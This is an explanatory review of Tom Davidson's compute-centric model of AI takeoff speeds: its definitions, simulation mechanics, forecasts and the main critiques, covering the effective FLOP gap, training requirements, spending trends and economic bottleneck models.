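# Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff speeds and its critics

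## What the model calculates and what it predicted

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing some useful work to matching or surpassing people at nearly all of it. A short takeoff would leave little time to notice warning signs and act on them, and would make it more likely that one developer ends up far ahead of the rest. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), estimated the length of takeoff by simulating AI investment, AI research and economic output together. His median estimate was about three years.

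Davidson announced a draft on 23 January 2023 in a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and Open Philanthropy published the finished report on 27 June. He started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, using comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain. She then extrapolated past trends to find when a developer could afford that much. Davidson replaced the trends with equations from growth economics, in which progress depends on how much research gets done, and let AI do part of that research before it could do all of it. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded the simulation, known as the Full Takeoff Model. Visitors to its website can enter their own assumptions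 and see how the results change, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains.

### What takeoff speed measures

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Part 1 of the full-length version, *Takeoff speeds report*, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Even a plumber's work includes some cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing a fault and choosing a repair. The report weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

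In Davidson's model, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. To "automate" the task, there must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could do half of all office work would automate almost none of it if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

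Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because one success such as self-driving cars might account for it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of that went to labour, so 20% of labour's share is roughly $10 trillion a year. Based on AI's revenues, he estimated that the systems of early 2023 were below 1%.

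Davidson's takeoff period ends with AGI, which he defines as AI, either one system or many, that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Other writers have used that point as the start of takeoff. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level, which Davidson guessed would take less than a year.

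These predictions concern what AI could do. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and separates it from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world. Economists can measure impact through GDP, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had earlier defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson expected impact to lag behind capabilities in most circumstances. Regulation, caution or a shortage of machinery might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for years, so AI could pass both of his milestones while people still did most office work. A sudden loss of control over AI could have the opposite effect. Davidson trusted his capability forecasts more because forecasts of impact need further assumptions about law, equipment and adoption, though he acknowledged that capabilities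 would be harder to measure.

### From computing to years

The model measures AI progress by the amount of computing used in training, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Because algorithms improve, a FLOP achieves more over time. Davidson corrects for this with "effective compute", which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms to get the same result, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten.

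Davidson's central guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, a one followed by 36 zeros. For AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, he assumes 1e32. The ratio between the two, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten). He considered anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, based on the loose evidence he could find. The approach assumes that enough computing would have produced AGI even with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount of computing needed.

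Takeoff speed then becomes a matter of distance and speed. The distance is the gap. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which has three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add (exactly so here, since Davidson uses continuously compounded rates). He splits the last factor again, into the world's total spending on AI computing and the share of the world's computing that goes to the largest run. The split matters because total spending can keep growing for a long time, while the share soon reaches a ceiling.

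Davidson expected investment to speed up after "wake-up", when companies and governments recognized AI's value. In the model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After wake-up, in his central case, world spending on AI computing grows by about 22% a year and software efficiency by about 31%. FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, and its growth then gradually speeds up. Together, these increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The rate is nearer 0.7 while developers are also giving that run a larger share of the world's chips.

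With a gap of 4 OOMs, the growing share supplies 1 OOM and then stops. The other factors grow at the same time, so the share adds no time of its own, and the length of takeoff depends on the remaining 3 OOMs. At 0.4 OOMs a year, these take 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. A gap of 2 OOMs would leave only 1 OOM for the slower factors and take about two and a half years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by two-thirds, which is one reason the size of the gap matters so much to the forecast.

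### One step of the simulation

The simple calculation leaves out any help from AI, as if developers showed each system to investors but never put it to work. The Full Takeoff Model adds that help by advancing in small time steps, each following the same sequence.

At each step, the program first multiplies the factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run. A fixed curve converts this into the share of tasks that AI can perform, rising from 20% at 1e32 to 100% at 1e36. The program then checks whether there is enough computing to run as many copies of the AI as needed. Davidson found that this requirement seldom limits automation, since a world with enough computing for an enormous training run can usually run many copies of the resulting AI.

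The model then calculates how automation affects output. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a field of research. The human researchers can put all their time into the other half, which doubles their output on each of those tasks. The AIs at least keep pace on their half, so total output at least doubles. Any further gain depends on how many AIs are working and how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. In the model, AI never takes over some of the work. Physical equipment always accounts for a fixed share of the tasks in hardware research and the wider economy, as does computing for experiments in software research.

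The extra research raises software efficiency and FLOP per dollar. Davidson models both with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard model in which research effort produces progress but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. He estimated from the record of graphics chips that every doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Because progress depends on cumulative spending, it responds slowly when annual spending accelerates. If annual research spending suddenly began to grow at 17% a year instead of about 5%, the cumulative total would take around eight years to reach even 10% annual growth, because it includes decades of earlier spending.

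Automation in the wider economy also raises GDP, which increases the money available for training. If world growth went from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run would grow four percentage points faster. By the end of the step, better software, cheaper computing and a bigger budget allow a larger training run. AI can then do more tasks, and the sequence repeats.

At first, people still supply most of the acceleration. The *Takeoff speeds report* roughly estimates that AI starts to contribute more than rising human investment to software and hardware progress when it has automated about 25% of tasks. For spending on computing, the threshold is about 45%. These estimates ignore bottlenecks, which would raise both thresholds somewhat. Even so, takeoff as Davidson defines it begins close to the point where AI's contribution becomes larger.

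### The forecasts

The full model, run with Davidson's central values but without AI's contribution, gives a takeoff of about 12 years. This is longer than the simple calculation's 8 years because the full model includes more delays, such as the time needed to build up a large stock of new chips. Including AI's contribution shortens the takeoff to about 5 years.

The three-year median comes from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs, each with its own random draw of the uncertain inputs. Davidson gave every input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, with half the probability on each side of the best guess. He also linked some inputs, so that a draw with a high training requirement for AGI tends to have a wide gap and slower growth in investment. He redid any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many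 of the wide gaps, because a wide gap combined with a modest requirement for AGI would mean that systems that already existed could reach the 20% mark. The median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3, and the median takeoff fell to about 4 years.

The final one-year reduction occurred because the sampled inputs also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In those runs, AI already does much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, so progress is fast from the start.

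| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff in years, main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff in years, Davidson's adjusted view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Takeoff in years, lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Year of full automation, main simulation | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Year of full automation, lower training requirements | 2027 | 2033.7 | 2054.9 |

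The takeoff figures from the simulations cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. Even among those, the 90th percentile is more than fifteen times the 10th, so "about three years" is the middle of a very wide range. The range depends on the inputs Davidson chose, and he described his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The medians also vary a little between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page on a development copy of the model's website, gives 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff.

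Davidson widened the range further in his own estimate. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, which a model of smooth progress cannot produce. He also lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%, because the model skips the time needed to gather data, put new systems to work in AI research and move people to other tasks. Together, the two changes leave the median almost where it was. Neither accounts for a deliberate slowdown out of concern about catastrophic risk. Davidson made both changes by eye, so the second row of the table reflects his judgement of what the simulation misses.

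Davidson's model gives a median year of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date of 2053 for AGI, although both start from the same distribution of training requirements. Most of the difference arises because Davidson's model includes partly capable AI speeding up research and enlarging the economy. Davidson also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise faster and further than Cotra assumed in Bio Anchors.

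Davidson acknowledged that his median requirement of 1e36 FLOP was high compared with some other estimates. When he reran the analysis with a median of about 1e31, full automation arrived in 2033.7 and takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. An earlier date goes with a shorter takeoff for two reasons. If AGI is not far beyond existing systems, the gap between AI at the start of takeoff and AGI cannot be wide. The largest training run would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so developers would have more room to raise that share quickly.

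### Spending since 2023

Davidson assumed that world spending on AI computing would double about every three years after wake-up, which can now be checked against events. He thought the speed of chip production would be the limit, so he looked for cases of production growing under heavy demand. The revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had grown at 14% to 29% a year. Munitions output in the Second World War had mostly grown at 20% to 45%, and a new chip factory took two to five years to build. He turned these into three rough ranges and averaged their midpoints to get 22%, or about 25% a year in ordinary annual terms. Anything below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him.

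Spending by the largest technology companies has grown much faster than that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of roughly $400 billion in 2025. They planned to spend more in 2026 than the total implied by either Davidson's central growth rate (about $500 billion) or his upper limit (about $600 billion).

The comparison is rough because capital spending includes land, buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses, and the figures cover only four companies rather than the whole world. Davidson also meant growth in the number of chips, excluding price rises, whereas a company's budget grows when chips become more expensive. It is also uncertain whether wake-up has happened, since it depends on a share of tasks that he expected to be hard to measure. Still, his figure of 25% looks too low for these two years, because items other than chips would have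 to account for a great deal of the increase to bring growth in AI computing down to that rate.

Faster growth in spending would shorten takeoff if it continued throughout. If world spending on AI computing grew at 40% a year, Davidson's upper limit, instead of 22%, the growth rate in the simple calculation would rise from 0.4 to about 0.48 OOMs a year, shortening the 7.5 years to about 6.3. But rapid spending before the 20% mark can lengthen takeoff because, as Davidson pointed out, developers who have already given their largest runs a big share of the world's chips have less room to raise that share later. If they could not raise it at all, all 4 OOMs would have to come from the slower factors, which would take ten years at his original 0.4 OOMs a year.

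## How much harder full automation is than 20% automation

Davidson's figure of 10,000 for the effective FLOP gap is a guess based on several kinds of weak evidence. It also assumes that enough computing would have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms, meaning that experts in 2020 would have built AGI if they had received that computing and two to five years to experiment and design a training run. If AGI needs an idea that nobody had in 2020 and that no amount of computing could replace, the gap has no meaningful size.

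The 1e36 FLOP requirement is based on Bio Anchors. Cotra's median for "transformative AI", which would speed up economic growth about tenfold, was 1e35 FLOP. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson multiplied this by ten because he expected AGI to be harder to build than transformative AI.

### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

Davidson explains the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI's progress to water rising over a landscape of human skills. The water covered low-lying skills such as arithmetic and chess early, while science and art are on higher ground. If each task's area is proportional to its economic value, the gap is how much further the water must rise to go from covering 20% of the landscape to covering all of it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

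| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | At most about 12 OOMs, if AGI needs 1e36 FLOP | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | At most about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | About 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Task horizon | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
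| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The first two rows give an upper limit on the gap. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3e24 FLOP, so AGI at 1e36 FLOP was about 12 OOMs away. He judged that even a run 300 times larger, at about 1e27 FLOP, would not produce AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks, so the gap is at most 9 OOMs.

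To estimate how much more compute AI would need to improve within a domain, Davidson compared two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). After trying both, he guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do all of them. The estimate from the board game Go was much smaller, at 1 to 3 OOMs to get from an intermediate amateur to the world's best player. That gap is 2,800 rating points, and each doubling of training had added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's Go program.

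To compare domains, Davidson used an extrapolation by Lukas Finnveden of how larger GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. In that extrapolation, the first benchmark passed 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson cut this to 3 because newer training methods improved faster with scale, then added 2 because paid work is much more varied than the benchmarks.

The evidence from brains points to a smaller gap. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, which multiplies training compute by 100 and gives a gap of 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains do not have ten times as much experience, and if the data stays the same,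 the gap is only 1 OOM. Davidson recognized that AI's strengths differ from any person's, since even a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do.

"Task horizon", a concept from Bio Anchors, is roughly how long a model must work before the result shows whether a change to it was an improvement. If ten seconds is enough for the first 20% of tasks but AGI needs a month, each piece of feedback for AGI requires over 100,000 times as much computing, which alone would make the gap more than 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this little weight because he was unsure how useful the concept was.

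The last row concerns how companies use AI. An AI might write a good presentation from a carefully formatted plan, but someone must first prepare that plan. If such obstacles are common, employers may automate little of a job until AI can do almost all of it, and the 20% mark would come shortly before the 100% mark.

Davidson settled on a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in compute. He thought a gap of less than about 2 OOMs was inconsistent with AI's uneven strengths, and one of much more than 5 was inconsistent with the effect of brain size on IQ. His estimate rises with the compute AGI requires, from about 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI needs 1e30 FLOP to 5 to 6 if it needs 1e38 or more.

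### Lower bounds and new algorithms

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of the draft objected to this use of the evidence because the range of skill within one domain does not measure the gap between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for AI. AI has already passed the best humans in some domains while barely starting on others. The range in Go can overstate the gap because it includes amateurs whom nobody would pay to play, but it can also understate the gap because it leaves out every harder kind of work.

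The reviewer also pointed out that several of the figures are lower bounds. Brain size and IQ, for example, reflect how much harder tasks become for people, but some tasks are harder for machines for other reasons. If one comparison shows that the gap is at least 1 OOM and another shows that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, and averaging them is a mistake. Some sources of difficulty may also add up. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game *StarCraft II* partly by trial and error, took about 4 OOMs more training than a language model of similar size. If tasks that need this kind of training also vary in difficulty by 4 OOMs, the total gap could exceed 8. This objection to Davidson's method is convincing and points to a slower takeoff than his.

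Yet the reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster, because of algorithmic tricks that Davidson's model cannot represent. The main example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Davidson's software term measures how much computing an algorithm saves on a task that AI can already do, so it leaves out tricks that let existing models do new kinds of tasks. The reviewer would not have been shocked if such a trick led to AGI within a few years.

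The model can capture part of this effect by letting AI make up for a smaller training run with more compute when it works on a problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the AI model 30 times larger. He thought this tradeoff could cut the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, which would bring the forecast forward by about five years. The draft left this option off, and the reviewer urged him to turn it on.

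The same comments raise a mathematical problem with effective compute. In Davidson's model, a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. But some algorithms gain more as training grows. The reviewer's evidence is a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of two designs for processing sequences: the transformer, on which modern language models depend, and the older LSTM. The two performed equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Above that point:

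LSTM computing ÷ 3.5e18 = (transformer computing ÷ 3.5e18)^1.18

A transformer therefore matches an LSTM trained with about ten times as much compute at 1e24 FLOP, and one trained with about 1,400 times as much at 1e36 FLOP. Applying the 1e24 estimate at 1e36 would understate the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 150, and three such advances would raise the error to a factor of several million. The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation extends a measured curve many orders of magnitude beyond the data. But if the pattern holds, each new algorithm helps more near the top of the gap between 20% and full automation than near the bottom, and AI would cross the gap faster than Davidson's model predicts.

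### How the code spreads out the tasks

The AGI requirement and the gap fix only two points on the curve that relates computing to automation. To fill in the rest, the program takes the seventh root of the gap and divides the AGI requirement by that root raised to a power that depends on the share of tasks. The power is 4 for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the start of the curve.

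Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than Davidson assumed, perhaps because they require learning by trial and error, but keeps the same estimate for the first 20% of tasks. They would raise the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and widen the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7, which leaves the 20% threshold at 1e32.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Threshold with AGI at 1e36 | Threshold with AGI at 1e39 |
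|---|---|---|
| Start of the curve | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the model, the new belief makes the easy tasks easier to automate, although it did not concern them. Because wake-up happens at 6% automation, it arrives about two and a half years sooner, and so does the surge of investment. One critic rewrote the formula so that the thresholds below 20% did not change. With the same inputs, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6.

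Davidson defends the formula by arguing that if tasks bunch closely together above 20%, they probably do so below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it fails when there is a specific reason to think the hardest tasks are unusual. The formula also conflicts with his own expectation that the stretch from about 1% to 20% would be roughly as large as the stretch from 20% to 100%, or larger. It makes everything below 20% only half as large as the stretch above.

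### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI sooner?

Davidson concluded that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. A wider gap between 20% and full automation lowers the 20% threshold, so AI that can help with research arrives sooner and has more time to speed up the remaining progress toward AGI. When he experimented with the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

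That is true if only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap may change other things too. Suppose takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into real work. AI would then probably also be worse at making up for a shortage of human researchers, and employers might not pay for the long computations that let a smaller model match a larger one. The critic who rewrote the formula tried this combination in the original model, with a gap of 7 OOMs, stronger research bottlenecks and no option to use more compute at runtime in place of training compute. Takeoff was slower and AGI came later, even though the requirement stayed at 1e36. The correlations Davidson singles out as most important in his Monte Carlo analysis do not link the gap to research bottlenecks. His conclusion therefore describes the effect of one input, and is a poor guide to what evidence of a slow takeoff would mean for the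 date of AGI.

He also argued that takeoff will last more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop. AI at the 20% mark would attract enormous investment and speed up its own development. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold each year during takeoff, or about ten million times in ten years. If that is still not enough to reach AGI, then AGI must be extremely far beyond AI at the 20% mark, which he thought was itself well beyond the systems of 2023. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without an AGI requirement of at least 1e38.

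The argument works if computing power is the constraint on AI. But AI might automate the easy tasks quickly while the remaining ones need specialized data that takes years to collect. Investors might then lose interest, and takeoff could last well over a decade even with a modest computing requirement. The model cannot represent this scenario because it has no input for data, an omission Davidson lists among its limitations.

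### The training requirement in 2026

Several later forecasts also base their requirement on Bio Anchors, so their agreement with Davidson is weaker support than it might appear. For example, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), Epoch AI's later model of AI and the economy, GATE, used the Bio Anchors method to set its requirement.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the method has held up fairly well and that its dates were off mostly because it assumed growth that was too slow, especially in algorithms. Cotra had combined several estimates, including some that required AI to learn to plan over seconds, hours or years. By early 2026, AI could do many tasks that take people hours, which rules out the shortest version. Alexander also doubts the longest, since people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. But the high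 and low estimates roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on that essay, found a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide little evidence about 2020 algorithms, even though the requirement is defined in terms of those algorithms.

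A rough calculation also suggests that 1e36 is too high. GPT-3 used about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and the Epoch AI figures that Alexander reports imply that effective compute has since grown about 10.7-fold a year. Six years at that rate gives about 1.5e29, and a slightly later date or larger starting figure would bring the largest runs of 2026 close to 1e30. With Davidson's central values, automation begins at 1e30. AI in 2026 could therefore automate almost nothing, which is hard to believe of systems that can do hours of skilled work. Effective compute is hard to measure, and the estimate could be off by an OOM or more, but the mismatch is large.

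John Crox, whose 2025 review of Davidson's model Alexander draws on, estimated the requirement for AGI by starting from existing systems. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, put their effective compute at about 1e27, and used Davidson's curve to estimate how much more AGI would need, which gave a requirement of 2e32. Together with faster growth in computing and algorithms, this moved the estimated date of full automation from about 2040 to around 2030. His estimate still depends on the gap between those systems and AGI. When he assumed that they could do only 1% of research tasks and that AGI was 8 orders of magnitude away, the requirement returned to 1e35.

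### A short gap, a sudden jump or a long wait

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, entered much lower values in the model. He used an AGI requirement of 3e29 and a gap of 2 OOMs, which puts his 20% threshold at 3e27. On his values and the rough estimate above, AI has already passed that threshold and is close to full automation. His requirement fits the systems of 2026 better than 1e36 does, but his values will have been too low if training runs grow well beyond 3e29 and people still do much of the world's cognitive work better than AI.

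A sudden jump could make takeoff short even if the gap is wide. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%, defining such a jump as more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening at once. He accepted that jumps are not especially rare in the history of technology, but found the specific arguments for one in AI unconvincing.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought, are close to what the reviewer of Davidson's draft had in mind, so they provide a partial test of the reviewer's forecast. The length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster when these models appeared in 2024. Alexander treats this as a bend in the trend and finds no break in how AI improves with scale. This kind of training helped, but it did not take AI straight to AGI. That result modestly supports Davidson's low probability,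 though the reviewer's forecast covered the whole decade.

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that full automation of remote work was probably a long way off. His median estimate was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing as it had been, it would match the value of the world's remote work in seven or eight years. But he expected that growth to slow, as internet companies' growth slowed tenfold after the dot-com boom.

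Erdil's main argument about difficulty starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly, such as seeing and moving, are very hard for computers. Evolution has had a long time to make the brain efficient at those tasks but almost none to make it efficient at arithmetic. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research that requires an AI to act on its own. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work with long contexts, images and sound, and many steps. To replace all remote workers, AI would at first need at least as much computing as those workers' brains perform.

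AI's progress on hours-long tasks since then weakens Erdil's case somewhat, but much of the evidence comes from software, and he had warned that coding gives a misleading picture of other work. His point about the compute needed to run AGI also becomes stronger if the training requirement is low. Davidson estimated that a world able to train AGI with 1e36 FLOP could run about 10 trillion copies of it. If AGI needs far less training compute, it could arrive when the world has far fewer chips, and Davidson acknowledged that there might then be too few copies to replace every worker.

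## How far the tasks AI cannot do hold back output and growth

The effective FLOP gap determines how far AI has to advance during takeoff. How much AI speeds up its own progress depends on the tasks it cannot yet do, because people and machines still have to do them. Davidson models this with an equation from the economics of automation and applies it to GDP, hardware research and software research.

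### The task formula

In a simple version of the model, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over a share x of tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labor, and total output rises by at least that factor.

With an unlimited number of AIs, output rises further, but only up to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on how well more output on one task makes up for little on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, or with ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output on some tasks leaves the total finite. The full range is:

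1/(1 − x) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ equal to 2/3 and the upper exponent equal to 3. If AI automates half the tasks, output at least doubles, and with unlimited AI labour on those tasks it could grow eightfold. At 90% automation, output grows by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

He called the evidence for this value only "weakly-relevant", and a different value changes the ceiling a great deal. If ρ is −1.25 (σ of about 0.44), the exponent falls from 3 to 1.8.

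| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum if ρ = −0.5 | Maximum if ρ = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 12 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 63 times |

The two ceilings are close together at the start of takeoff but differ by a factor of 16 at 90% automation. Even so, when Davidson varied the model's inputs one at a time, the strength of this bottleneck in research ranked only sixth in its effect on takeoff speed. The AGI training requirement and the gap mattered most. One likely reason for the bottleneck's low ranking is that the minimum increase does not depend on ρ and is already tenfold at 90% automation.

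### Physical capital and the growth forecast

In the full model, some tasks require physical capital (machines and equipment), so output has a limit even after AI has automated all cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a GDP increase of about fourfold instead. On either figure, a shortage of equipment would hold back the economy much more than hardware research.

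This limit applies only while the stock of capital stays the same. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* considers an economy in which robots and AIs replace all human workers while every sector keeps its present techniques. It could grow to many times its current size within a decade because it could keep building more machines. The first part of the series estimated a doubling time of about one year, before adjusting for saving. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* roughly halves that time by allowing for better choices among existing production methods. These estimates need robots that can do all physical work, but Davidson's 100% mark covers only cognitive tasks, so a world that had just reached AGI might still have to develop and build those robots.

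Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis gives these median doubling times, in years, as full automation approaches:

| Years before full automation | World output | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

World output would therefore be growing by about 3% a year ten years before full automation, 9% five years before, 33% two years before and about 170% in the final year. No growth rate on record is close to that last figure. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, no doubling of world output since the year 1100 has taken less than a third as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that AI would produce a couple of doublings, each taking a third or a quarter as long as the last.

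Davidson warned that the model's growth rates for world output are too high, because AI in the model is put to work as soon as it is capable enough. In practice, regulation and customers' distrust would delay its use. He expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which do not deal with the public. Workers in the model also move to new tasks immediately, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. In a forum comment, Davidson accepted that this would be wrong if AI took over a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He thought AI was less likely to take over a whole job within AI research, so the error would affect GDP more than takeoff speed.

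### Weak links

Many economists expect much slower growth. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They showed that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold back growth, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument using American data since 1950. They call the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links" because the weakest one limits total output.

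Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which would lower the ceilings in Davidson's formula to about 2.7 at 50% automation and 27 at 90%. Their evidence comes mainly from studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital, which have produced estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because companies can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes labour and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

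They also point out that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that businesses pay for computing has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. A low σ implies such a fall, because as computing becomes abundant, its price drops faster than its use grows. On this evidence, Davidson's σ of 2/3 looks too high.

The difference matters a great deal for output. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by this factor:

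(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and that automating all of it would raise output by only about 18%. With Davidson's value of σ, the same formula gives 125%. The 18% estimate also excludes anything the displaced workers would produce elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would be nearly 50%.

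Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth over time, with automation producing ideas that lead to further automation. In one version, machines everywhere improve as they have in American business as a whole, where their productivity at each task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the other, they improve as they have in the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points.

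| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend | Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back into itself. Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback approximately as:

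(growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth in total output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It starts at 1.7% in the first simulation, which gives feedback of about 1, and at 4% in the second, which gives feedback of about 2. When feedback is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. A lower σ weakens the feedback, which is how weak links slow growth.

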